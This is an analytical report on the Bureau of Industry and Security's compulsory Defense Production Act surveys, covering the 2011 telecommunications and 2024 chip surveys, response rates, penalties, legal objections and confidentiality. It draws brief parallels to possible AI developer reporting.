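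When BIS asked about cybersecurity incidents, 7 percent of respondents reported one in the previous year and 11 percent reported one in the previous three years. These percentages are difficult to interpret because a company can only report what it notices. Of the 6,800 respondents to a question about advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time, only 2,212 said they could detect one, and 453 said they had encountered one in the past three years. The two-thirds who did not say they could detect such an attacker may have had one in their networks without knowing it.

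BIS ran a much smaller survey with the FBI's national cyber task force, which chose ten biomedical companies for a pilot study of how malicious hacking affected them and how they protected their commercially sensitive information. BIS visited sites, designed the questionnaire, handled compliance and tabulated the answers. The mention of compliance suggests that the companies had to respond, although Boylan and Phillips did not say so outright.

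Four of the ten companies had no written instructions telling employees how to report a cyber incident. The FBI also learned of one respondent's complaint that the bureau's warnings arrived a day or more late, when threat information had to arrive within minutes or hours to be useful. AI reporting would be closer in size to this pilot than to the larger surveys, because only a small number of companies develop the most advanced models. With ten respondents, BIS can visit sites and discuss the answers, but publishing combined figures without revealing who reported what is much harder.

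### The 2011 telecommunications survey

The survey that came closest to asking for test results went to telecommunications companies in April 2011. Bloomberg's *Obama Invokes Cold-War Security Powers to Unmask Chinese Telecom Spyware*, published later that year, described it as a hunt for Chinese spying. BIS described the survey's purpose much more blandly in its filing with OMB, saying it wanted to measure how often companies replaced their equipment, document how they bought and maintained it, and understand what affected the "reliability and integrity" of their networks.

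The two accounts are compatible. The request came from the Defense Department office responsible for the department's information networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security told OMB that the office wanted to manage the risks that a globalized equipment market posed to its information and weapons systems. The NSA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and three national laboratories helped with the study. A senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that the survey reflected "very high-level" concern that China and other countries could build spying capabilities into equipment they exported.

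Much of the questionnaire was an inventory of network equipment. In the draft version, also titled *National Security Assessment*, BIS asked companies to list the brand, quantity and expected service life of the equipment at each network facility. It also asked what would make them switch brands. The answer choices included poor security, poor reliability and better financing from a competitor. According to Bloomberg, companies also had to identify the manufacturers that offered the steepest discounts, because officials suspected that the Chinese government was subsidizing them.

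BIS also required companies to report who started software updates on this equipment, how often updates were made from outside the United States, and what procedures they had to keep updates secure. James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Bloomberg that updates were central to the government's concern. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, had offered to let people inspect its source code, but a clean inspection would not rule out a later update that added spyware.

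AI test results have a similar problem. A developer can test a model before release and then change it, so an old result may not apply to the version people are using. BIS dealt with this problem for equipment in 2011 by asking about the update process as well as the equipment itself.

The last substantive part of the draft, on "security assurance", went beyond procedures to what companies had found. For each facility, a company had to:

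- identify the types of equipment it tested for signs of compromise, choosing from a list that included routers, switches and file servers
- give the number of times in each year from 2007 to 2010 that it had detected unauthorized electronic hardware
- give the number of times its staff had detected "undocumented functionality" that could copy, alter or redirect data, or deny service, with separate figures for hardware and software

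Undocumented functionality is anything a device can do that its documentation does not mention. For instance, a router might secretly send a copy of its traffic to another address. This is a reasonable parallel to a dangerous capability that an AI developer did not intend and finds only by testing. The questions about unauthorized hardware and undocumented functionality appeared in the survey that companies received, not just in a draft, according to Bloomberg, which reviewed a copy.

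Even here, BIS asked only for a summary of the findings. A company that found two suspicious functions in its routers in 2009 would enter 2 under that year. It could add comments, but the questionnaire had no place for the test method, the raw results or the severity of each problem. A zero could mean that a company had tested thoroughly and found nothing, or that it had barely looked. BIS also prohibited respondents from pasting text into the answer boxes because its software could not process pasted answers, so a company could not simply copy in its test report.

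The security questions were about checks that companies already made. BIS did not tell them to run a particular test, and they could answer "No records kept" when asked where they kept records of suspicious components. Companies also had to say whether they reported suspicious equipment behavior to federal authorities, which suggests that the government did not assume it was already hearing about such cases.

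### How the carriers reacted

BIS had consulted the industry while preparing the study, and its filing lists AT&T and Verizon among the companies that offered advice. But on 8 June 2011, two trade associations, U.S. Telecom and CTIA, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce that they were "deeply concerned" about how the government would use and share the data. They also objected to the use of the Defense Production Act. Companies and the government had traditionally cooperated on national security voluntarily, and the associations saw a compulsory survey as a break with that practice.

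A former official told Bloomberg that some companies hesitated to cooperate after learning that in 2006 Chinese hackers had broken into the Commerce unit in charge of the survey. The companies asked for special measures to protect their data, and the official said the department refused. A completed questionnaire would have been valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it would show which equipment a carrier used and how the carrier checked for tampering. BIS extended the original deadline of 10 June after companies raised concerns about the handling of the data.

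According to the study's public summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security Assessment*, 89 network operators provided information. They included telephone and cable companies, internet providers and data center operators. BIS had originally planned to survey about 900 companies, but it probably surveyed far fewer, so 89 out of 900 shouldn't be read as the response rate. Bloomberg reported that the survey went to dozens of companies, and the summary describes a narrower study than the original plan, which also covered undersea cables and satellite ground stations.

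BIS had told OMB that it would publish a final report in August 2011 and give respondents a public version on request. The list of completed assessments dates the report to 2012, and BIS restricted it to authorized people in the Defense Department and other selected agencies. The public summary gives the study's goals and the types of question but none of the findings, so it doesn't show how many companies had found unauthorized hardware or whether anyone had found a hidden function in Chinese equipment. The study may have influenced later government decisions about foreign suppliers, but the summary doesn't show whether it did.

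## Do companies answer, and how good are the answers?

Thousands of organizations have answered these surveys, often after months of follow-up. The response rate can rarely be calculated, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually reports how many responses it received but is much less consistent in reporting how many questionnaires it sent and how many organizations it excused.

A survey can go wrong because a company never answers, returns a form with gaps, or answers fully and honestly but doesn't have the information BIS wants. Reminders and legal threats may help with the first two problems, but they can't fix the third. In BIS's survey of older types of computer chip, 44 percent of the manufacturers that answered could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned factories.

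### How many companies answer?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assumed a 75 percent response rate in its 2025 cost estimate for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It did not explain where the figure came from, and elsewhere in the same document it expected answers from all 28,000 recipients.

On its form, OMB asks an agency that has run a survey before for the response rate it achieved. In 2019, after more than 30 years of surveys, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave no rate and wrote that the number of participants would vary from study to study. In 2025, it marked that part of the form "not applicable".

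The counts for individual surveys are more useful, although most are incomplete. The last column of this table divides the number of answers by the number of questionnaires sent. This is cruder than a true response rate because the total includes organizations that BIS exempted from answering.

| Survey | Date | Sent | Usable answers | Exempted | Answers as a share of sent |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
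| Space industry, after 30 days | July 2012 | about 9,150 | 180 | 454 | 2% |
| Space industry, at the close | April 2013 | unknown | 3,780 | unknown | cannot be calculated |
| Critical Facilities, interim | May 2017 | about 10,000 | 6,884 | unknown | 69% |
| Telecommunications | 2011 | unknown (about 900 planned) | 89 | unknown | cannot be calculated |
| Microelectronics | 2023 | unknown (about 1,000 planned) | about 200 | unknown | cannot be calculated |
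| Mature-node chips | 2024 | unknown | 119 | unknown | cannot be calculated |

The space survey has the most detailed record. *U.S. Space Industry 'Deep Dive'*, by two BIS officials (Nelson and Botwin, 2012), reports its status a month after the first mailing. BIS had received 180 complete answers and 270 incomplete ones. Another 687 organizations were working on the form, and 158 had extensions. BIS had exempted 454, and 72 more had closed or been acquired. The remaining 7,346, about 80 percent of the list, were "outstanding". Even excluding the exempted, closed and acquired organizations, only 2 percent of the remaining 8,600 or so had sent complete answers. But this was an early count, and BIS had planned from the start to spend nine months collecting answers.

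The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 3,780 completed responses when it stopped collecting them in April 2013, according to its *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). The report's account of its methods does not give a response rate. Dividing 3,780 by the first mailing of 9,150 gives 41 percent. The true rate would be lower if BIS sent the second mailing it had planned, to the suppliers' own suppliers. It could also be higher, because BIS exempted organizations that provided none of the products or services on its list, which reduced the number that had to answer.

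The response rate could vary widely depending on how many organizations BIS exempted. Assuming BIS never sent the second mailing, about 44 percent of non-exempt organizations had answered by the close if it granted no more exemptions after the first month. If it eventually exempted 4,000 organizations, the rate would be 73 percent. After one month, BIS had exempted more than twice as many organizations as had finished the survey, although requesting an exemption is presumably quicker than filling in the form.

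The 69 percent for the Critical Facilities Survey comes from interim results that Boylan and Phillips presented in 2017. It probably understates compliance, because BIS was still sending the survey in waves and some recipients had had little time to answer. The true rate would also be higher if any facilities were exempted. But these recipients had an unusual reason to cooperate, because the agency that requested the survey also oversaw their facilities for classified work. A high rate among them is therefore weak evidence of how companies with no such tie to the government would respond.

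The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to survey about 1,000 organizations on microelectronics, but *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* describes a collection that involved about 200. BIS may have sent far fewer questionnaires than it planned, so the difference does not show that 80 percent refused. The 200 accounted for substantially all chip sales in the United States and more than 60 percent of sales worldwide. For a study of the whole market, that coverage matters more than the number of companies. It would be less reassuring in a study of small suppliers, where one workshop that never replies might be the only source of a part.

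Small organizations do answer. *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive"* (Nelson, 2014) lists 1,648 respondents to the space survey with annual sales under $10 million and 165 with sales over $1 billion, as well as 125 universities and 21 federal agencies. But it does not give a similar breakdown of the organizations that did not answer, so we cannot tell whether small firms were less likely to respond.

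### How BIS pursues late and incomplete answers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes many attempts to get a response before it turns to legal action, and in some surveys it starts well before the deadline. It told recipients of its rare-earth survey to confirm that the letter had arrived, name a contact person and find out whether related business units had received one. That gave BIS an early idea of which companies it might need to contact again.

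BIS assigns compliance staff to each assessment and writes detailed manuals for the work. It told OMB in 2019 that it might vary the type and frequency of its requests depending on whether the recipient was, say, a university, a company or a laboratory. This takes a lot of labor, and "compliance support" made up over 60 percent of the government's expected spending in BIS's 2022 cost estimate for the microelectronics survey.

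The 30-day deadline is also somewhat flexible. In its guidance for chip companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) encouraged those running out of time to submit an unfinished form, so that they had a response on record and BIS could advise them on the rest. BIS said it was normal for a company to get its first submission back with required changes and a later deadline. A survey is complete only when BIS certifies it. A company that submits a partial answer before the deadline and keeps working is therefore in a very different position from one that hasn't responded, even though neither has completed the survey.

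Incomplete forms can be common. In the one-month figures for the space survey, BIS listed 450 organizations' forms as either complete or incomplete, and 60 percent of those were incomplete. The final total of 3,780 counts only completed responses, and BIS does not say how many of them it had to send back first.

Exempted organizations belong in a separate group because they have shown BIS why they should not have to answer. Counting them as refusals would make compliance look worse than it is.

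BIS said it codified its survey rules in the Federal Register in 2015 "to facilitate compliance with surveys", which it expected to produce stronger and more complete assessments. It wanted companies to be able to find their duties, the grounds for exemption and the penalties in one place. It gave no figures for late or missing answers and did not claim that refusals were increasing.

There is no good evidence on whether the rule worked. The space survey came before the rule and most of the Critical Facilities Survey came after it, but their figures, 41 and 69 percent respectively, aren't comparable. The surveys went to different recipients, the 69 percent was an interim figure, and the 41 percent is not a real response rate.

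### Checking the answers

A completed form can still be hard to use if the company doesn't know some of the answers. BIS knew from experience that many suppliers, especially those several steps down the supply chain, knew what they sold but could not name the government programs that used their products. It therefore built the space survey around a list of 360 products and services, and asked about particular programs only if the company knew of them.

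The fixed list also meant that companies selling the same product picked the same entry. Nelson and Botwin explained that when companies describe a product in their own words, one may write "Integrated Circuits", another "ICs" and another "Int. Circuit", and an analyst then has to work out that all three sell the same thing.

BIS could then connect the answers. If a valve maker names a rocket company as a customer and the rocket company names the valve maker as a supplier, the two answers support each other. If only one of them mentions the relationship, an analyst can look into the mismatch. Nelson and Botwin also showed how BIS could link companies by name alone. A supplier that never answered could still appear on the map because its customer had named it, though BIS would learn nothing about its finances or spare capacity.

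BIS builds some checks into the form, and its staff review every submission for accuracy and completeness. If they have questions, they usually e-mail the company. These checks should catch an empty box or an answer that contradicts another. They are less likely to catch a believable but wrong number, such as an overstated factory capacity, unless another company's answers conflict with it. Section 705 would let the government inspect a company's books, but the routine checks BIS described to OMB did not include such inspections.

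BIS does not expect every answer to be exact. In the microelectronics surveys, it accepted estimates for many questions and let companies mark information as unavailable or indicate that they had little confidence in a figure. This makes the data less precise, but it is better than forcing companies to invent numbers to finish the form.

### When companies do not know: the 2024 chip survey

The mature-node chip survey, whose results the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported in December 2024, is the clearest case of companies responding but lacking information the survey asked for. BIS received data from 97 "end users", companies that put chips or components containing chips into their products. They came from six industries, including cars, medical equipment and aerospace, and together had nearly $3 trillion in annual revenue and used an estimated $111 billion worth of chips.

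BIS asked whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies:

| Answer | Share of end users |
|---|---:|
| Could not determine | 44% |
| Some products did | 38% |
| No products did | 17% |

The 44 percent is about 43 of the 97 companies. A press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) rounded this up to "about half". It also said without qualification that more than two-thirds of the companies' products contain Chinese chips, whereas the report said that 66 percent of products, measured by revenue, "contained or likely contained" at least one.

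A large manufacturer may be unable to answer because it doesn't know who made the chips in its products. A carmaker, for example, may buy a control unit from a parts company that bought the chips from a distributor. An American firm may have designed those chips and paid a Chinese foundry to make them. The carmaker's purchase records don't show any of this, and taking the unit apart may not help, because chips often have no visible sign of who made them. The brand didn't show where a chip was made either, because nearly all the Chinese-made chips in the survey came through American or European designers.

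One respondent told BIS that suppliers sometimes treated detailed information about components as proprietary and refused to share it. The duty to answer a survey does not give a company access to information its suppliers withhold. BIS had also told companies not to ask their suppliers for missing data. "We don't know" was therefore a legitimate answer, and punishing a company for giving it would have achieved nothing.

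Despite these gaps, BIS estimated that Chinese-owned foundries made 2.8 percent of the chips in the companies' products, or 1.3 percent by value. To check the value estimate, it grouped the companies by how confident they were in what they knew. The estimate was 1.6 percent for those with full confidence, 0.7 percent for those with fairly high confidence and 1.1 percent for the less confident.

BIS found this consistency reassuring, and it had some reason to. Companies knew nothing about the chips in 10 percent of their products by value. Even if Chinese foundries had made 10 percent of the chips in those products, the overall share would rise only to about 2 percent, assuming the products contained chips of typical value. But three large respondents accounted for 80 percent of the estimated use of Chinese-made chips, so a mistake by one of them could matter more than all the missing answers.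 The less confident companies may also have shared the same wrong assumptions.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to other companies. BIS called the recipients "a representative sample of U.S. industry", but did not state in its report how many it contacted or how it chose them. It focused on industries that use a lot of older chips. The 97 end users were very large, with average revenue of around $30 billion. Smaller manufacturers have less influence over their suppliers and may well know even less.

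BIS got firmer answers when it asked 22 chip suppliers a different set of questions, since suppliers generally know which foundries they hire. Chinese-owned foundries made less than 2 percent of the chips these suppliers sold. The suppliers could also explain their choice of foundries, and cost was the main reason. When a carmaker can't say where a chip came from, asking the chip's designer will probably work better than reminding the carmaker again.

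The missing information was also useful, because it showed that many government suppliers could not yet show whether they complied with a coming ban. From December 2027, federal law will bar government agencies from buying products that contain chips from certain Chinese firms. When companies knew or expected that a product used in the defense supply chain contained Chinese-made chips, they could name the foundry for only 23 percent of those products.

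### Would companies answer a voluntary request?

Agencies that ask BIS for help clearly think compulsion makes a difference. NASA used a BIS survey for a study of the civil space industry that Congress had ordered. COGR's *Civil Space Industrial Base (CSIB) Survey and Assessment*, a note from an association of research universities about a meeting with BIS, says the purpose of using the Defense Production Act was "to ensure robust participation and data integrity". This stated aim doesn't show how many organizations would have answered a voluntary survey.

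The Commerce Department sent out a voluntary questionnaire about semiconductor supply chains in 2021. Officials reportedly said they might use compulsory powers while the request was still open. Some companies may have answered to avoid an order, so the questionnaire is a poor test of what companies will do voluntarily.

The 2021 request is also hard to compare with the 2024 survey, which had different questions and no published response rate. In 2021, a chip company could legally leave out its customers' names, whereas under Section 705 it would have to provide them if BIS asked, even if it had promised those customers secrecy. Compulsion is therefore most useful for getting information that a company has but would rather not share. It would have helped little with the 43 or so manufacturers in 2024 that did not know who had made their chips.

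## What can the government do to a company that refuses?

If a company refuses to answer a survey, the government can ask a federal judge to order it to provide the information, and the judge can punish the company if it still refuses. The government can also prosecute the refusal as a crime. Section 705 sets the maximum penalty at a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, although the real maximum fine is probably $100,000 or $200,000. The court order is usually more useful, because a conviction punishes the company without producing the missing answers.

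### From a subpoena to contempt of court

BIS staff make the early decisions about whether a company has answered, whether the answer is complete and whether an excuse is good enough. If they are not satisfied, BIS may serve a subpoena, as it explained in the Federal Register when it issued Part 702. It can instead keep sending reminders for as long as it likes.

BIS cannot fine or jail anyone for ignoring a subpoena. It needs a court order, and it cannot go to court on its own because Section 706 of the DPA puts all litigation arising from the Act under the "supervision and control of the Attorney General". Justice Department lawyers therefore decide whether to sue over a missing questionnaire. They can file in any district where the company "is found or resides or transacts business", so they have many courts to choose from if the company operates nationally.

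The government must then show the judge that its demand is lawful and that the company has not complied, and the company can object. If the government wins, the judge can order the company to testify, produce documents or both. Section 705(a) does not mention an order to fill in a form. That could matter because BIS asks for some information that may not be in any existing document, such as a forecast of 2027 output. BIS describes the court's power more loosely, saying the court can order the company "to comply".

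The government could avoid most of this problem by demanding the underlying records and questioning an executive under oath. Section 705(b) also lets a company agree to a statement of what its records contain instead of producing the originals at a place the government chooses. That statement could look a lot like a completed survey.

The government can also go to court under Section 706, which BIS did not mention when it explained the penalties. If the President judges that someone has violated the DPA or is about to, the government can seek an injunction or "an order enforcing compliance". That wording is broad enough to cover an order to complete the questionnaire, and Section 706 does not require a subpoena first.

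A judge "shall" grant such an order once the government shows a violation, but the judge may still be able to refuse. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court interpreted nearly identical wording in the wartime price-control law. It held that a judge did not have to issue an injunction against a Washington department store that had broken the price rules by mistake and had tried to correct the problem. A company that had misunderstood a survey and was now working on its response could ask for similar treatment.

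A company that disobeys a judge's order is in contempt of court, and Section 705 sets no limit on the punishment. Judges often use contempt to force compliance, by fining a company for each day it refuses or jailing the person responsible until the company obeys. For a large company, these fines are the most serious financial threat in the process, and it faces them only after a judge has rejected its objections.

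### Prosecution for a willful failure

Section 705(c) makes it a crime to willfully fail to do something that the section, or a regulation or order under it, requires. Part 702 requires a complete and timely answer, so a company can commit the crime by ignoring a survey, even if BIS never sends a subpoena. In theory, prosecutors could file charges the day after the deadline.

The Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. Because the maximum sentence is one year, the offense is a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious kind. Prosecutors can charge it without a grand jury, but the defendant can demand a jury trial. Prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant had a duty to answer, failed to answer and acted willfully.

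Willfulness would probably be the hardest element to prove. In federal criminal law, it usually means that the defendant knew its conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which law it was breaking. The warning that BIS prints on the cover of each survey helps prosecutors show this knowledge, and a file of unanswered letters and emails would also make it difficult for a company to claim that it didn't know.

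A firm has not willfully refused to answer if its letter went to a closed office. Neither has a carmaker that truthfully says it cannot tell who made the chips in its cars. But a company that has the information and marks it "unavailable" could be charged under Section 705 and also with making a false statement.

The outcome is less clear for a company that knows BIS wants an answer but sincerely believes the survey is illegal. In *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964), the Supreme Court concluded that prosecutors could not use the penalty in the tax law against someone who challenged a tax summons in good faith. A court might apply the same reasoning to Section 705, but the company could not count on it. Sending BIS written objections before the deadline would be much safer than saying nothing and explaining later.

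Prosecutors could charge the company, the manager who decided not to answer, or both. Only the manager could go to prison.

### How large can the fine be?

The maximum fine in BIS's rules is $10,000. Congress put that figure in Section 705 in 1992, raising it from $1,000. But 18 U.S.C. 3571, which sets maximum fines for federal crimes in general, allows much more.

Under that law, a judge can generally impose a fine up to the highest of three amounts: the maximum in the law that creates the crime, the standard maximum for that class of crime, or twice the money that someone gained or lost through the crime. For a Class A misdemeanor that does not cause a death, the standard maximum is $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organization.

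Congress can set a lower maximum fine for a particular crime, but only if the law that sets it exempts the crime from the general maximum "by specific reference". Section 705(c) contains no such reference, so its $10,000 figure does not cap the fine.

A defendant could reply that Congress chose $10,000 in 1992, several years after the general fine law took effect, and must have meant it as a cap. That argument has some force, since a later Congress can always depart from an earlier one. But Congress had already specified the wording it would use to set a real cap, and it did not use that wording in 1992. The better reading is therefore that the higher figures apply.

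| Who is convicted | Figure in Section 705(c) | Standard maximum under 18 U.S.C. 3571 |
|---|---:|---:|
| An individual | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| A company or other organization | $10,000 | $200,000 |

The rule about twice the gain or loss will rarely add anything. A company that ignored the drug survey would save about $1,160 in staff time at BIS's rates, and twice that is $2,320. The gain could be much larger if the company had hidden something that would have cost it a contract, but prosecutors would then have to prove the amount. A judge can also refuse to apply the rule if the calculation would complicate the sentencing too much.

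These are maximums, and a judge could impose far less. A $200,000 fine could ruin a machine shop with ten employees but would hardly matter to the manufacturers in the 2024 chip survey, whose revenue averaged about $30 billion. A company of that size would have more reason to worry about contempt, or about what a criminal conviction would do to its standing as a government contractor.

### How courts test a demand for information

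Courts usually enforce an agency's demand for information if the agency has the power to investigate the subject and asks for relevant material in reasonably clear terms. Two Supreme Court decisions established this approach shortly before Congress passed the DPA in September 1950.

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers resisted subpoenas from the Labor Department official who enforced the minimum-wage law. They argued that the law did not cover them and that the government needed evidence of a violation before it could demand their records. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. An agency can demand records to find out whether the law covers a company, and it does not need the probable cause that police need for a search warrant. But the agency must be pursuing a purpose that Congress authorized, the records must be relevant, and the demand must not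 be excessive for that purpose.

*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) is closer to a BIS survey because it involved written reports. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier ruling against them. The Court said an agency could demand information even out of "official curiosity", provided the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

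The Court also expected companies to take their complaints to the agency before asking a judge for relief. A survey recipient that finds the questions too burdensome should therefore use BIS's procedures for exemptions and extensions. If it never asked BIS for more time or a narrower request, it would have trouble persuading a judge that BIS had been unreasonable.

How these tests would apply to Section 705 is less certain. In the section's early years, the government used it for price control. A 1953 amendment, since repealed, protected information that the Office of Price Stabilization had obtained under the section. Disputes from that period would have been about whether a merchant's books showed illegal prices. They could not settle how far BIS can go in a study of industrial capacity, because Congress did not add the sentence on industry studies until 2003.

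The wartime price-control cases still help in interpreting similar wording, as *Hecht* shows. But a company that fought a survey today would mostly rely on general law about agency subpoenas. That law strongly favors the government when the survey is about titanium supplies or the capacity of drug plants. BIS would have a harder time if the link between its questions and the industrial base were disputed.

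### Objections a company could raise

A company's best general defense is to show that BIS is using the survey for a purpose outside the DPA, such as building an antitrust case. An argument that BIS chose a poor subject or that the study would be useless would be unlikely to succeed.

This would be difficult in most surveys because the DPA defines national defense so broadly and the section leaves much to the President's discretion. However, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts may not defer to an agency's reading of a statute simply because the statute is ambiguous. A judge would still have to respect the discretion that Congress gave the President, but would decide independently what counts as an industry study.

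A company can more easily argue that a survey is too burdensome, but that argument is also hard to win. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a well-known Federal Trade Commission case, a federal appeals court expected companies to tolerate some disruption but would intervene if compliance threatened to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder their normal operations. A 20-hour survey will not do that to a large manufacturer. A five-person workshop has a better case, but BIS can respond by exempting the workshop.

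A company could also accept the survey as a whole but object to questions that have little to do with its subject. If BIS asked a titanium supplier for details of an unrelated software business, a judge could enforce the questions about titanium and strike out the rest. Most companies would probably do better to negotiate over a few such questions than to refuse the whole form.

The objection that a survey duplicates existing data has unusually good support in the statute, which rules out a survey when adequate data are available from another agency. BIS reads this to mean data available to BIS, but the words "to BIS" are not in the statute. A company that had already given the same figures to the Food and Drug Administration, for example, could argue that the data were available from another agency even if BIS could not get them.

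BIS could answer that data held in another agency's files are not really available. That is a sensible reading, especially where the law forbids the other agency to share them. The company's argument would be stronger if BIS had not asked the other agency for the data. Either way, the objection would remove only the duplicated questions, and a judge might consider copying a few figures onto a second form too small a burden to argue about.

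Companies can also withhold confidential communications with their lawyers. This privilege protects the advice and the request for it, but not the underlying facts. If a lawyer commissions a report on a factory's security, the company may be able to keep the report private, but it still could not refuse to say how many break-ins the factory had. Companies have no similar privilege to withhold trade secrets.

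The Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination does not protect corporations, but an individual could still rely on it when testifying. Section 705 originally had its own procedure for giving such witnesses immunity and making them testify, but Congress removed it in 1970, in the law that created a general immunity procedure for federal witnesses. An individual may also be unable to withhold business records that a regulation requires them to keep. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court let the government use a fruit wholesaler's sales records against him because the price-control rules had required him to keep them.

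A missing OMB control number is the simplest defense to prove, since the company only has to point to the cover of the survey. But it may not defeat a later subpoena to that company. The Paperwork Reduction Act covers inquiries into a whole industry but generally not investigations of a specific company, so BIS could argue that the subpoena was such an investigation and needed no number. The company would reply that BIS was using the subpoena to enforce a survey that nobody had to answer.

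Finally, a company could dispute BIS's authority to issue the subpoena, because Executive Order 13603 does not clearly delegate that power for industry studies. Even if the company won, the President could amend the order to delegate the power explicitly.

### Has BIS carried out the threat?

BIS's publications do not make clear how often it has used these powers. In the Federal Register, BIS explained what it may do to a company that refuses, but gave no example of having done it. When a member of the public commented that the government had seized equipment from telecommunications companies in 2011 for criminal charges, BIS replied that it does not seize property under the DPA in connection with criminal charges. It did not mention any subpoenas or lawsuits.

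BIS could have enforced a survey even if there are no published cases. If a company complies with a subpoena, the subpoena may never become public. An application to a court normally appears on a public docket, but it could be filed in any federal district, and the government may drop it as soon as the company answers. A prosecution is the most visible step, but a guilty plea to a misdemeanor may not lead to a written opinion.

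So published court decisions are a poor guide to the number of subpoenas and a somewhat better guide to the number of contested lawsuits. Counting the subpoenas would require BIS's own files, and counting court cases would require searching dockets across the country, where some entries might not mention a survey.

Enforcement could be rare because the threat of it is enough to make companies respond. A company's lawyers will normally tell it to answer a letter that cites a federal law and mentions prison, especially when answering takes a day or two. Many recipients also want to stay on good terms with the Pentagon, and BIS decides whether some of them can export their products. BIS can then get the information it needs by calling the company.

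But the response figures suggest that BIS also leaves many refusals alone. Even if it exempted 4,000 of the organizations in its first space-industry mailing, about 1,300 answers would still have been missing when the survey closed. If the government had sued only one in 20 of those organizations, it would have filed about 65 cases. That many cases from a small survey office would be hard to miss, so BIS very probably did not pursue most of these organizations.

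BIS also seems to plan for unanswered surveys. It assumed in its 2025 cost estimate that a quarter of recipients would not respond. Some of them may have good reasons, but BIS probably would not assume so many non-responses if it expected to pursue every refusal.

The most likely explanation is that the threat works on companies with lawyers and government business, while BIS rarely acts on it against small firms whose answers it doesn't need. That approach is reasonable for a survey of thousands of suppliers, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a large company decided to fight. BIS would then need the Justice Department to take the case, and both would risk a ruling that narrowed a power they have been able to use for decades.

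### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would raise both fines in Section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000, the one for failing to provide information and the one for officials who unlawfully disclose it. The increase is not specific to surveys, since an early text posted by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) made the same change to the fine in section 103, in the part of the DPA about government orders that companies must prioritize.

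The bill's higher fine would probably make little legal difference to a company that ignores a survey. Under the general fine law, an individual already faces a fine of up to $100,000 and a company up to $200,000. The bill changes the number in Section 705(c) but doesn't exempt the crime from those maximums, so the limit for companies would stay at $200,000. The main practical effect would be to put a larger, more intimidating fine on the cover of the survey.

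Other changes in the version published by the U.S. Congress could help companies resist. The bill would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion" from Section 705(a), so that the government could seek only necessary information. It would also limit industry studies to information "essential" to perform them. A company could then argue that a question about job vacancies, for example, was useful to BIS but not essential.

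Those two edits may matter more than the fines, because they would weaken the government's position in disputes it might lose in court. The Congressional Research Service focuses on the fines and on a new ban on collecting sensitive personal information. The ban covers information about an identifiable person that could cause "substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience, or unfairness" if lost or disclosed.

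Most survey questions are about companies, so the ban would affect only a few. But some answers could identify people even without their names. In the Critical Facilities Survey, 72 facilities reported a total of 125 Iranian employees, so some of them must have had only one. A manager at one of these might reasonably ask whether the bill allowed BIS to collect that number together with the facility's address.

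The bill would also require anyone challenging an action under the DPA in a civil case to file in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A California company could no longer ask its local district court to block a survey. If the government sued first, the company could probably still raise its objections in that court, though the wording does not settle this completely. The bill leaves in place the district courts' power to enforce subpoenas, and a company defending itself is not bringing a case.

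Sources disagree about when the House Financial Services Committee approved the bill. Bill Sponsor, a legislative tracking site, dates the 41–0 vote to 4 March 2026 and the committee's formal report to 15 April. The Congressional Research Service dates the vote itself to 15 April. The tracking site is more likely to be right, because it lists the vote and the report separately and the bill was before the committee at a meeting on 4 March.

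H.R. 7688 has not become law, but its contents could still pass as part of the annual defense authorization act. The House adopted a DPA reauthorization as an amendment to that act by voice vote, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reports that the House passed the defense bill 216 to 212 in July, with a provision that would extend the DPA through 2031.

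It is not clear whether the House also adopted the changes to Section 705. The Cloakroom's summary mentions only the reauthorization and the President's powers to provide financial support and allocate resources. A June draft amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) also includes the tenfold increase to the fine in section 103. The House may have adopted that text or a simpler extension.

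The Senate had not passed a defense bill by 29 October. The Legal 500 reported that the bill's supporters had lost a vote to begin debate, and that negotiators would probably have to work informally from the House bill and a Senate committee's version. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for 65 years, so the bill is still a promising way to change the DPA. In the meantime, the $10,000 figure and the President's broad discretion presumably remain, because the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the September stopgap law changes only the DPA's expiry date.

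## Who may see what a company submits?

BIS staff can read everything a company submits, and the public normally sees only totals and percentages. It is less clear what other agencies, Congress and the courts may see. Section 705(d) forbids anyone to publish or disclose a confidential answer, but it does not define "disclose", and BIS's promises to companies are mostly about disclosure to the public.

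### The rule in Section 705(d)

Under the U.S. Code, a survey answer is confidential if the President deems it so or if the company that supplied it asks for confidential treatment. BIS deems every survey answer confidential under section 702.3 of its rules, so companies don't have to ask.

A company may still request confidential treatment itself. BIS kept that option in its rule because the statute provides for it, although it said in the Federal Register that the request would probably be redundant. Including the request in the cover email could be worthwhile, because the statute would continue to protect a company that had asked if BIS ever stopped treating all answers as confidential. Only the company that supplies the information can make the request. A parts maker whose name and delivery times appear in a customer's answers cannot, and it may never learn that its customer received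 a survey.

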